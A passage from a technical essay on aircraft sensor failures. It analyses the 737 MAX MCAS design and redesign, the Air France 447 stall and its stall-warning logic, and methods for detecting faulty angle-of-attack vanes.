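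The French BEA and the NTSB also thought the report said too little about the crew. The BEA pointed out that the pilots did not carry out the procedures for a stall warning or unreliable airspeed before MCAS activated, that the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, and that nobody reduced thrust. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the statement of cause, but objected to the suggestion that the aircraft was unrecoverable, since the procedures of the time would have allowed the crew to recover.

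These criticisms are probably right about what the crew could have done. The directive said that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting its power, and the aircraft would have been much easier to control at a lower speed. But the pilots had to work this out within a few minutes, while a false stall warning continued throughout. The design relied heavily on the crew to respond this way after one sensor failed, and Boeing had accepted that reliance on the basis of its hazard assessment.

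### What the hazard assessment left out

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS, up to its full movement, as major in the normal flight envelope. If a vane fails once in 100,000 hours, the rate used in earlier examples, a function that relies on one vane just meets the target for a major failure but fails 100 times too often to meet the target for a hazardous one. A single vane was therefore acceptable only if pilots could reliably cope with a false activation.

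Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about them:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any increase in control forces.
- They would follow the memorised procedure for the failure.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing expected pilots to begin reacting in three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the tailplane by about 0.8°, a third of a full activation, which takes ten seconds.

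The US House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX describes a 2012 simulator test with a ten-second scenario that one of Boeing's own test pilots considered catastrophic. Boeing had not yet extended MCAS to low speeds. The test showed that a slow reaction was possible and could be very dangerous, but one pilot's result cannot show how common slow reactions are.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the tailplane. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and felt the column becoming heavier. Boeing reasoned that pilots should respond the same way whatever caused the movement. The NTSB objected that the cause matters, because a faulty vane affects much more than the trim. The stall warning computer on the same side uses the vane's reading, so the stick shaker starts. The air data unit uses angle of attack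 to correct its pressure measurements, so the airspeed and altitude readings also become wrong. Alerts appear when the two sides' readings differ by more than 5 knots or 200 feet for over 5 seconds.

A crew in this situation has several problems at once, and the trim is not the most obvious one. The trim movement also differs from the runaway that pilots practise, because MCAS stops when they press the trim switch and starts again several seconds later. After the accidents, Boeing expanded the runaway stabiliser checklist to include movement that is not continuous.

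An alert that the vanes disagreed might have helped. The MAX was supposed to have one as standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines, not including Lion Air, had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The alert would have identified which sensors disagreed, but its procedure at the time gave the crew nothing to do, so it is unclear how much it would have helped.

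None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The crew on the flight to Jakarta found the right solution, but only after several activations. If nine in ten crews responded as expected, the chance that three in a row would not is 1 in 1,000. Three flights are a small sample, and other crews may have dealt with false activations that went unreported. Even so, the assumption looks far too optimistic for a fault with these symptoms.

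### Whether MCAS is a stall protection

Boeing has always denied that MCAS is an anti-stall system. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the accidents, said MCAS was meant to give the aircraft the handling qualities pilots prefer. The FAA's description, in which MCAS makes the column feel heavier, supports his account.

The JATR was less sure. *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reproduces the panel's findings on this point. Certification rules require an aircraft to show clearly that it has stalled, for example by dropping its nose in a way the pilot cannot easily stop. The panel suspected that the nose drop in Boeing's tests with flaps and landing gear up came from MCAS moving the tailplane, not from the wing. It considered that MCAS and a related function could count as stall identification or stall protection,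 depending on how the aircraft stalls without them. The NTSB reports that the stated purpose of the March 2016 revision was to improve stall characteristics and stall identification at low speed, which counts against Boeing's denial.

In Boeing's favour, the FAA reports that later tests showed the MAX's basic stall characteristics meet the rules with or without MCAS, so the aircraft does not need MCAS to stall safely. The agency still requires MCAS, or something equivalent, for the column forces.

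Whether MCAS counts as stall protection matters for regulation, since a stall protection system would have drawn closer attention during certification. It makes little difference to the effect of a bad sensor. MCAS commanded the nose down when the measured angle of attack passed a limit, so a false reading could activate it just as it could activate a stall protection system.

### Acting on either vane or on both

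With two vanes, a designer can have a function act if either reads high or only if both do. Suppose that, in any hour, each vane has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reading falsely high and the same chance of failing to show a high angle when there is one. If the vanes fail independently, the probabilities are:

| The function acts if | False activation | Missed activation, if the function is needed |
|---|---|---|
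| One chosen vane reads high | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Either vane reads high | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both vanes read high | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Common-cause failures would raise each 10⁻¹⁰ figure, but the tradeoff would remain. Requiring both vanes to trigger the function prevents nearly all false activations but doubles the missed ones, while letting either vane trigger it prevents nearly all missed activations but doubles the false ones.

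Which is better depends on the harm each error does and on how often the aircraft needs the function. Let H_false and H_missed be the harm from a false and a missed activation, and q the probability that the function is needed in a given hour. Leaving out the very small terms, the either-vane rule costs 2 × 10⁻⁵ × H_false per hour and the both-vanes rule costs 2 × 10⁻⁵ × q × H_missed. Requiring both vanes is therefore better when

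H_false > q × H_missed

The case for requiring both vanes is clear for MCAS. Airliners seldom come near a stall, so q is tiny, and a missed activation only leaves the pilot with a lighter control column than the rules allow. False activations contributed to the loss of two aircraft. Even for a protection whose missed activation could be fatal, a small q favours requiring both vanes unless a false activation is almost harmless.

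The either-vane rule suits warnings better than control functions, because a false warning does not move the control surfaces. On the 737, each vane operates the stick shaker on its own side, so one bad vane can set it off. The accidents suggest that the harm from a false warning is easy to underestimate. The stick shaker took up some of the attention that the pilots needed to notice the tailplane moving.

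### The 2020 redesign

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. MCAS now uses readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for longer than a set time with the flaps up, the computers switch off MCAS and the speed trim function it belongs to for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5° to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for real differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610 caused a difference almost four times that large.

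If the vanes agree to within 5.5°, the computers take the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and the value they chose last time, which starts at zero. If the left vane reads 8°, the right reads 12° and the previous value was 5°, they choose 8°. If the readings are the same at the next sample, the three numbers are 8°, 12° and 8°, so the value stays at 8°. The chosen value therefore follows the lower reading when the angle is rising and the higher reading when it is falling. As a result, MCAS activates only when both vanes are above the threshold, and both must come down before it resets. A small oscillation in one vane has hardly any effect.

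MCAS still operates on a single vane if an air data unit detects that the other vane's circuit has failed and labels its data invalid. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because the damage such a failure could do is now limited.

MCAS can activate only once each time the angle of attack goes from low to high, and only if that change happens after the flaps are up and the aircraft is in manual flight. A vane that reads high from take-off onwards would probably never trigger it. If the pilots use the trim switches, MCAS pauses and may then complete the rest of its original movement, but the total stays within 2.5°. To limit repeated activations, the computers also compare the tailplane's position with where it was when MCAS first activated, and switch MCAS off before the difference becomes too large for the pilots to hold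 the aircraft level with the column alone.

Boeing said these changes would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. That seems justified for a single miscalibrated vane, since the comparison, the activation condition and the limits would all have to fail. Two vanes that read too high by similar amounts would still agree, so only the limits would help.

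The FAA also stopped allowing safe flight to depend on how fast the crew carries out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the tailplane controls. The review had found an extremely unlikely computer fault that violated this requirement even without MCAS, so Boeing made the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. One can now block the other if they disagree for a total of one second. The alert for disagreeing vanes now works on every MAX, and the repair manual for the vanes includes an independent check for bias. Airlines had to test both vanes on every aircraft before it flew again. Boeing added or revised eight checklists, and pilots had to complete special training.

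On a redesigned MAX, a faulty vane like Lion Air's would not cause the tailplane to move, and it would trigger a warning that requires no action. The stick shaker would still start at take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings would still disagree. When two vanes disagree, comparing them does not show which is wrong, so European regulators also asked Boeing for a third source of angle of attack, calculated from other measurements.

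## Air France 447: what happens when the protection withdraws

Since its redesign in 2020, MCAS switches itself off when the 737 MAX's two vanes disagree. Airbus had made a similar choice for stall protection on the A330. When the flight control computers detect unreliable airspeed data, they turn off stall protection and leave the crew to prevent a stall. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The airspeed readings were unreliable for about a minute, during which the pilots climbed into a stall. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

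### How ice crystals removed the protection

The aircraft was cruising in cloud at 35,000 feet and about Mach 0.8. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains how ice crystals can block a heated pitot probe in such conditions. Crystals that hit the outside of the probe bounce off, but some enter the opening. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can remove the water, they build up inside and the calculated airspeed drops. The blockage usually clears in a minute or two.

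All three probes were flying through the same ice crystals, so voting alone was a weak defence. The A330's flight control computers used the median of the three speeds, as they did for most flight data. If they had rejected one speed and the remaining two then disagreed, they rejected those as well and switched to alternate law. But two blocked probes can give similar low readings, which pulls the median down.

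A second check covered that case. If the voted speed fell by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers also switched to alternate law. An aircraft that really slowed down so quickly would be decelerating at

15.4 m/s² ≈ 1.6 g

which is far beyond what an airliner can do in cruise, so blocked probes are a much likelier explanation.

On Air France 447, this second check worked. The speeds from air data units 1 and 2 both fell at about 02:10:04 UTC. Within about a second, the autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. The speed from unit 3 fell about two seconds later, and the automatic throttle and flight directors stopped working. On the left-hand display, the airspeed dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

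The blocked probes also distorted the altitude reading. The air data units correct the static pressure according to Mach number, so the false drop in Mach made the pilots' displays show a descent of about 300 feet that had not happened.

### What the crew lost and what they could see

The computers had switched to alternate 2B, the control law that applies when they have rejected all three air data units. It does not protect against a high angle of attack or high speed, but it still limits load factor. Moving the stick forwards or back still commanded a load factor, and the tailplane still trimmed automatically. Moving it sideways now controlled the ailerons and spoilers directly. The aircraft therefore felt almost normal in pitch but unfamiliar in roll.

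On a conventional aircraft that is losing speed, the pilot has to pull back more and more to hold altitude, which gives some warning of a stall. The A330's computers raise the nose and trim the tailplane without any such effort from the pilot. According to the BEA, the certification authorities accepted this behaviour because the envelope protections made up for it. In alternate 2B the aircraft still handled normally in pitch but without those protections, so if it had too little thrust it could slow down and stall with the stick at neutral.

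The central message display reported the loss of the autopilot and automatic throttle and the change to alternate law, but not the cause, which was that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The message about alternate law included the note "PROT LOST", which is the same for every kind of alternate law, although some kinds keep more protection than others. The display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought could lead a crew to see overspeed as the main risk. On the pilots' speed scales, the marks for the limit speeds disappeared, including the one for the stall warning, and a small red flag reading "SPD LIM" appeared.

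Normal law never returned, although the left-hand airspeed was correct again after 29 seconds and all three displayed speeds agreed about half a minute later. This was probably because the A330's flight control computers did not resume using an air data unit once they had rejected it, as was also the case on Qantas 72. The BEA found that alternate law lasted until the end of the flight in 12 of 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on the A330 and A340.

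The computers that run the autopilot and flight directors follow a less strict rule and accept the air data again as soon as two units agree. In two of the 13 earlier cases, this allowed the autopilot to re-engage while two speeds agreed but were both wrong. A permanent change to alternate law avoids restoring a protection on false data, but it also means that a fault lasting a minute removes the protection for the rest of an ocean crossing.

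### From cruise to stall in under a minute

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on the A330 and A340. His colleague had more than twice as many hours. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right, and the co-pilot who was flying corrected the roll but also pulled back on his sidestick.

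| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects and alternate law begins |
| 02:10:10 to 02:10:13 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds, then mentions alternate law |
| 02:10:23 | The aircraft is climbing at about 6,000 feet per minute |
| 02:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed becomes correct again, at 223 knots |
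| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues; the angle of attack is about 6° |
| About 02:11:06 | All three displayed airspeeds agree, at about 185 knots |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns; the aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

In ten seconds the pull raised the nose to 11°. At that altitude the engines could not sustain such a climb, so the aircraft was trading speed for height. If thrust only balances drag, the speed V₂ after a climb of height h from an initial speed V₁ is

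V₂ = √(V₁² − 2gh)

At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, an A330 moves through the air at about 461 knots. A climb of 3,000 feet would reduce that to about 380 knots. Flight 447 lost more speed than that because thrust was too low even for level flight when the autopilot disconnected. The air also gets thinner with height, so the wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight.

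At Mach 0.8, the A330 cruises at an angle of attack only about 1.5° below the one that triggers the stall warning.

The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The co-pilot flying lowered the nose, and by 02:10:49 the angle of attack was just under 5°, but the aircraft was still climbing. When the stall warning began two seconds later, he applied full thrust and pulled back again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with its pitch and angle of attack both at about 16°, then began to fall.

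As the pilot pulled back on the sidestick, the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 3° to 13° nose-up in about a minute, where it stayed until impact. The same function had left XL Airways 888T badly trimmed a few months earlier. The A330 has another mode, for extreme attitudes, that stops the automatic trim. Because the computers had rejected all the air data, only inertial measurements, such as a bank angle above 125°, could trigger this mode, and they never reached the required values.

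At impact the aircraft was descending at 10,912 feet per minute with a ground speed of 107 knots. Those figures give a flight path about 45° below the horizontal. The nose was 16° above it, so, leaving out the wind, the angle of attack was about

16° + 45° = 61°

The engines were running at high power and the control surfaces were responding to the sticks as designed.

### Why the stall warning stopped in the stall

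The stall warning remains available in alternate law and depends on the angle-of-attack vanes. On Air France 447 the vanes were working, but the warning also used airspeed in two ways, and both caused problems.

The angle of attack that triggers the stall warning falls as Mach number rises, and the A330 uses the highest valid Mach number of the three. When ice had blocked all three probes, even the highest value was far too low, so the threshold jumped to about 10°, well above the measured angles. The BEA calculated that the first warnings should have lasted until about 02:10:15, with another from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. Instead, the crew heard two fragments, which were easy to dismiss as false.

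The second concerns the vanes. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the air data units mark the vanes' angle-of-attack readings invalid, and the stall warning stops. Airbus included this rule because a vane needs enough airflow to line up with it, and one hanging loosely in slow air could set off false warnings.

The rule that discards angle-of-attack readings when measured airspeed is below 60 knots fails in a deep stall. A pitot probe measures speed properly only when it points roughly into the oncoming air. With the air arriving from 40° or more below, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the aircraft was still moving fast. The figures at impact correspond to about 150 knots along the flight path, which is more than enough airflow for an angle-of-attack vane to work. The computers discarded a correct angle of attack because the angle itself had made the measured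 airspeed too low.

The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, just after the captain came back. It then returned whenever the speeds or angles became valid again, ten times in all. Pushing the nose down lowered the angle of attack, which brought the measured speed back above 60 knots and restarted the warning, while pulling up silenced it. To a pilot who did not know about the 60-knot rule, the correct response of pushing down seemed to cause the stall, and pulling up seemed to end it. The BEA found that the co-pilot twice pulled up after the warning had restarted.

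It is uncertain how much difference the stall warning's cut-off made. The crew had already failed to respond during 54 seconds of continuous warning, so the cut-off cannot explain the stall. It probably made the situation harder for the captain to understand, because he returned to the cockpit as the warning became intermittent. The BEA thought that by then it was doubtless too late to regain control. It nevertheless recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low airspeeds, as Flying's *the final chapter* notes.

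### Earlier flights on which crews kept control

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected without crew action in every case. The longest continuous loss of reliable readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. All the aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, and their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents.

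These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear that handing control to the pilots is safe. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. The BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had followed it. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights, and nearly all the crews who heard it thought it was irrelevant. Most crews seem to have kept control simply by leaving the nose near its cruise position or descending a little.

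A fourteenth case more closely resembled Air France 447. On 12 November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13° and the angle of attack reached 10°. But when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The Air France crew first reacted in much the same way, but responded to the stall warning in the opposite way.

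Thirteen safe outcomes are also weak evidence of a low risk. If one crew in 20 lost control after such a failure, the chance of seeing no accident in 13 cases would be

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

or about even. Airbus, Air France and the authorities nevertheless took comfort from this record. The BEA found that they regarded the risk as under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path. They did not take into account that crews were not using the procedure.

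AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) cites the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with the type of probe used on Flight 447 since at least 2002. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, EASA had confirmed how serious the failure was but decided not to make new probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France began modifying aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident.

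### Handling, training, displays and design

The clearest evidence about the crew's handling comes from a simulation of the first 50 seconds. Without any input from the pilots, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. So the co-pilot's nose-up inputs caused the climb, and losing the autopilot and the protection did not by itself put the aircraft in danger.

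The BEA found the pilot's first pull on the stick fairly easy to understand, because he was startled, the aircraft was rolling, and his display showed a loss of height. It could not establish why he kept pulling. Before the fault, he had wanted to climb out of the cloud, and he may have continued with that plan. He may also have feared an overspeed. He reduced thrust just before the long stall warning, later said he had the impression that they had speed, and tried to extend the speed brakes. The shaking that comes before a stall can feel like the effect of flying too fast.

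Training had not prepared the pilots for this. Both co-pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but there the speeds disagreed and no messages appeared. On the real flight they had a long list of messages and did not connect it with the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming. One extra degree of angle of attack corresponds to a loss of about 5 knots at low speed, for example on approach, but about 25 knots in cruise, so a pilot who judges the margin before a stall by airspeed alone can easily overestimate it.

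The flight directors may have misled the co-pilot. Their bars disappeared when the air data became invalid and came back whenever two air data units agreed. When the bars returned at 02:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly what the aircraft was then doing. From 02:10:47 until 02:11:40, during most of the continuous stall warning, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The recorded pitch stayed close to the bar. The BEA thought the co-pilot was probably following it, although no recording can show where he was looking. Following Airbus's procedure would have removed the bars, but the crew would first have had to recognise the fault.

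The cockpit was also noisy. An alert that the aircraft had left its selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, and they may not have registered it. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display to confirm it, and in alternate 2B the speed scale did not show where a stall would begin. The sidesticks are not linked, so the other co-pilot could not easily see or feel that his colleague was still pulling back.

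The prolonged pull is the only part of the crew's behaviour that looks unusual. Many other crews were surprised by the failure, did not use the procedure or doubted the stall warning. A safety assessment that relies on pilots has to allow for such reactions. The pull was the direct cause of the stall, but the design gave the co-pilot no physical resistance, no clear diagnosis and, for part of the time, an instruction to climb. Better training or a simple message that the airspeeds were unreliable might have made up for those weaknesses.

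### The French trials

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. The court found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026) adds that the companies' civil liability was acknowledged at the time.

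Prosecutors asked for acquittal at the first trial but then appealed. At the second trial, in autumn 2025, they asked for convictions. They argued that Airbus had underestimated the probe failures and given crews too little information, and that Air France had not trained its pilots to deal with iced probes.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. The appeal court did not rule out pilot error but found that nobody had properly prepared the pilots for an extremely complex failure. Both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus said it would take the case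 to France's highest court.

The judgment goes further than the BEA, which does not assign blame but listed the crew's inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. The evidence supports the court's view that the pilots' mistakes had causes of their own. It less clearly supports the word "solely", since the TAM pilots began with a similar mistake and corrected it.

### Whether stall protection could have saved the aircraft

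Stall protection in normal law is designed to contain inputs like the co-pilot's, but whether the computers could provide it depended on whether their data was good enough.

The angle-of-attack vanes worked well enough for the protection to use. The BEA noted that vane 1 moved a little more sluggishly than the other two, but this had no effect on the systems. The protection's limits also depend on Mach number, and the measured Mach numbers were falsely low. If the computers had kept the protection on and used them, the limits would have been too high, as the stall warning threshold was. Test pilots judged the shaking at the aircraft's true speed and an angle of attack of about 10° strong enough to deter them from going further. A protection that allowed a higher angle could have let the aircraft stall.

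But the airspeed readings recovered in time for the long stall warning. The left-hand airspeed was correct from 02:10:36, and the right-hand probe had cleared by 02:10:46 at the latest, when the angle of attack was still around 5°. The warning began at 02:10:51, at the right angle of attack for the true Mach number. The aircraft began to shake two seconds later, and the shaking became strong at about 02:10:57.

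If normal law had returned once two airspeed readings agreed, it could have limited the angle of attack before the stall. Even with a ten-second wait to confirm the agreement, it would have returned at about 02:10:56. The crew might still have been confused and the aircraft might have lost several thousand feet, but it would probably have remained flyable. The protection could not have returned much later, because the A330 leaves normal law when the angle of attack exceeds 30°, and the vane data would in any case have become invalid once the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots.

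Restoring the protection automatically is also risky, because two probes can agree and both be wrong. The limits rise if blocked probes read too low, which makes the protection too permissive, but if the probes read too high, as they can in a climb, the limits fall and the protection may push the nose down on an aircraft that is flying normally. The computers could reduce this risk by comparing the probes with a speed from other sources. The BEA made this comparison after the accident, when it calculated the Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature and found that it matched the recorded values well.

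The crew of Lufthansa 1829 had to stop a false activation of the protection, which shows why Airbus could not simply keep it on at all times. A design that restored the protection after a brief airspeed fault but still let the crew switch it off would have suited both that flight and Air France 447.

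## Checking sensors against a calculated angle of attack

An airliner's other instruments provide enough information to calculate its angle of attack without a vane. Engineers call the result a synthetic angle of attack. Because the calculation does not depend on the vanes, it can reveal when two or three vanes have frozen at the same angle. On an aircraft with only two vanes, such as the 737 MAX, it can also help show which one is wrong when they disagree.

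### Two ways to calculate the angle

The simplest calculation rearranges the relation between pitch, θ, and the flight-path angle, γ. With the wings level and the air still,

α = θ − γ

The aircraft's inertial instruments measure pitch directly. They also provide vertical and horizontal speed, and the ratio of the two gives the flight-path angle. The instruments are inside the fuselage, where ice and birds cannot reach them.

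The other calculation uses lift. The wing carries the aircraft's weight W times the load factor n, so

nW = qS(C₀ + C_α·α)

where q is the dynamic pressure, S the wing area, C₀ the lift coefficient at zero angle of attack and C_α its increase per degree. Solving for the angle gives

α = (nW/qS − C₀) / C_α

Engineers find C₀ and C_α in flight tests. In service, accelerometers measure n, and the pitot and static pressures give q. The crew enters the weight before departure, and the computers can then subtract the fuel burned.

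Take an aircraft with round, made-up figures: a weight of 600,000 newtons (about 61 tonnes), a wing area of 120 m², C₀ of 0.2 and C_α of 0.1 per degree. It is flying at about 250 knots near sea level, where q is about 10,000 pascals, with a load factor of 1. The lift calculation gives

α = (600,000 / (10,000 × 120) − 0.2) / 0.1 = 3°

If the aircraft's nose is 5° up and it is climbing at about 880 feet per minute, its flight path is 2° above the horizontal, and the pitch calculation also gives an angle of attack of 3°. A vane with the same error as Lion Air 610's would read 24°.

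### Errors in wind and near a stall

Raab and Fezans tried both calculations on recordings from flights of the German Aerospace Center's A320 research aircraft in which the vanes worked normally. They wanted to find out how much a calculated angle can differ from a working vane's reading, since any check has to tolerate at least that difference.

In one recording, the aircraft banked 20° in a steady wind of about 42 knots. The vane's angle of attack rose from about 3° to 3.4°, but the angle calculated from the inertial instruments rose to 5.2°. These instruments measure motion relative to the ground, not the air. When the aircraft banks, part of a horizontal wind blows towards its underside or its top, which changes the difference between the inertial angle and the actual angle of attack. The angle calculated from lift stayed close to the vane's because that calculation uses measured air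 pressure.

Rising air causes a similar problem. At 250 knots, an updraft of 1,600 feet per minute adds about 3.6° to the true angle of attack before the aircraft's pitch or path has changed. The pitch calculation does not include this increase at first, but the lift calculation does, because the updraft also raises the load factor.

Near a stall, the lift calculation was less accurate than the inertial value. In another recording, the aircraft slowed to 112 knots in light wind, and its angle of attack rose from about 9° to nearly 17.5°. The inertial value followed the vane, but the lift calculation ended up almost 2° too low because it assumed that lift increases linearly with angle of attack, when the real curve flattens near a stall. A computer that treated the calculation as correct would have registered a working vane as reading almost 2° too high, just when stall protection depended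 on it.

A third check compares rates of change. With the wings level and no sideslip,

dα/dt = ω − (g/V)(n − cos γ)

where ω is the rate at which the nose is rising, in radians per second, and the last term is the rate at which the flight path is bending upwards. This check needs no lift model, and a steady wind does not upset it. If a vane has frozen, the left side is zero whatever the aircraft does.

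During the slow approach to the stall, the two sides differed by no more than 0.3° per second. However, the angle of attack was rising by only about 0.13° per second, so a frozen vane would have caused a smaller difference than the normal fluctuations. Averaging over several seconds would make the fault easier to see but delay its detection. In perfectly steady flight, the check cannot find a frozen vane because the true angle of attack isn't changing either.

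Raab and Fezans recommend using the lift calculation in steady flight and the rate check during manoeuvres. They left tests with a simulated blocked vane for later work, so their results show how often such checks might raise false alarms, but not how well the checks detect frozen vanes.

### When a difference counts as a fault

The basic test subtracts the calculated angle from the vane's reading:

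r = α_vane − α_calculated

The computers declare a fault if the magnitude of r stays above a threshold T for N samples in a row. As with voting, a higher T or N means fewer false alarms but slower detection. If a vane drifts by 0.5° per second and T is 3°, the error takes 6 seconds to reach the threshold, and the computers then need N samples to confirm the fault.

The number of samples seems at first to be a cheap way of preventing false alarms. Suppose the computers compare the two values ten times a second, the errors follow a normal distribution, and T is three standard deviations. If the error in each sample is independent of the last, the false alarms are:

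| Samples in a row | Confirmation time added | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | about 97 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | about 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | about 0.0007 |

Real errors are not independent in this way. The effect of wind in a turn lasts as long as the turn, and a wrong weight can affect the calculation for the whole flight. Waiting for more samples does little against such errors, so T must exceed them.

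A large T causes problems in cruise, where protection thresholds are low. In the earlier example of an aircraft flying at 2.5° with a protection threshold of 5°, a vane that read 2.5° too high triggered the protection. A comparison with T set to 3° would not reject that vane. One solution is to use a small T in steady cruise, where the lift calculation is most accurate, and a larger T near the stall.

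### The calculated angle as a third sensor

*An Innovative Angle of Attack Virtual Sensor for Physical-Analytical Redundant Measurement System* (Vitale, Corraro and colleagues, 2021) proposes supplementing an aircraft's two vanes with a calculated angle of attack. The team works at CIRA, Italy's aerospace research centre, which developed the estimator with Aspen Avionics for light aircraft that have no vane. They report that several hundred private aircraft have used it since July 2015 without any problem.

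The estimator uses an extended Kalman filter, which predicts how quantities will change and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter estimates angle of attack, sideslip and wind together from airspeed, satellite navigation and inertial data. The lift coefficients come from a short calibration flight at two speeds.

In simulations of light aircraft, the calculated angle of attack had a root-mean-square error (an average that emphasizes large errors) of about 0.9° in level flight and just under 3° in the most violent stalls. Most of the error arose because this version of the calculation used a fixed aircraft weight instead of the actual one.

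The proposed system for airliners compares the two vane readings and the estimate in pairs. If one value differs from both of the others by more than set thresholds for long enough, the system rejects it and takes a weighted average of the other two. The team simulated climbs, descents, cruise with a gust, and stalls. In each run with a fault, one vane was wrong by 5 to 15°, drifted, or, in the stalls only, froze.

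They then repeated the runs with a correction for the weight error. While the two vanes agree, the system measures how far the estimate differs from them on average and subtracts that amount. With the correction, the climbs, descents and cruise runs produced no false or missed alarms. The results for stalls were less clean:

| Fault in one vane | False alarms, uncorrected | False alarms, corrected | Missed faults, uncorrected | Missed faults, corrected |
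|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 1.2% | none to miss | none to miss |
| Constant error | 22.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Drift | 26.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Frozen | 28.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8% |

The correction removed about nine in ten false alarms, but the system went from missing no frozen vanes to missing 7 in 250. This is probably because the uncorrected estimate tended to read too high near a stall, which made a vane stuck at a low angle easier to detect.

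The system is designed to handle only one faulty vane at a time. If two vanes froze at similar angles, as on Lufthansa 1829, they would still agree with each other, and the system would reject the estimate. The system also corrects the estimate towards the vane readings when the vanes agree, which could hide the fault. If the angle of attack changed slowly, the estimate would keep being adjusted towards the frozen readings.

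To catch two frozen vanes, designers would have to use the calculated angle as something other than a third vote. If both vanes disagreed with it, the computers could warn the crew or switch off the functions that can push the nose down. That would prevent some false activations, but an error in the calculated angle could then disable a protection even though the vanes were working.

### A fault detector that learns from examples

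A neural network can learn to recognise faults without an explicit formula for lift. In *Augmented Imagefication*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used a network designed to classify photographs. They arranged 30 seconds of flight data as a grid, with 15 rows for quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack, acceleration and rotation, and one column per second. The network sorted each grid into one of six classes: no fault, loss of airspeed, drift in angle of attack, extra noise in angle of attack, drift in sideslip, or extra noise in sideslip.

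The team trained it on simulated flights of a cargo aircraft and a large airliner. They tested it on about 410 minutes of data, including 97 minutes from real flights of another airliner and a fighter, and added artificial faults to all of it. The best version in the first round of tests classified 97.7% of samples correctly. A smaller, tuned version reached 98.7%, and the team ran it on the kind of small computer that could fit in an aircraft.

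The network did impressively well on data that included other aircraft, given that it was trained only on simulations. But the team also used the test data to compare versions during training, which tends to make the best result look better than it would on new flights. The angle-of-attack faults were limited to errors of 5 to 10° and added noise, so the network was not tested on a vane frozen at a plausible value.

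An accuracy of 98.7% is also far too low for a flight control system. If the network made a decision every second and its errors were equally common in normal flight, it would be wrong about 47 times an hour. Requiring several matching decisions would help, but consecutive grids share most of their data, so the network is likely to repeat an error from one grid to the next.

### When one fault affects both sides of the comparison

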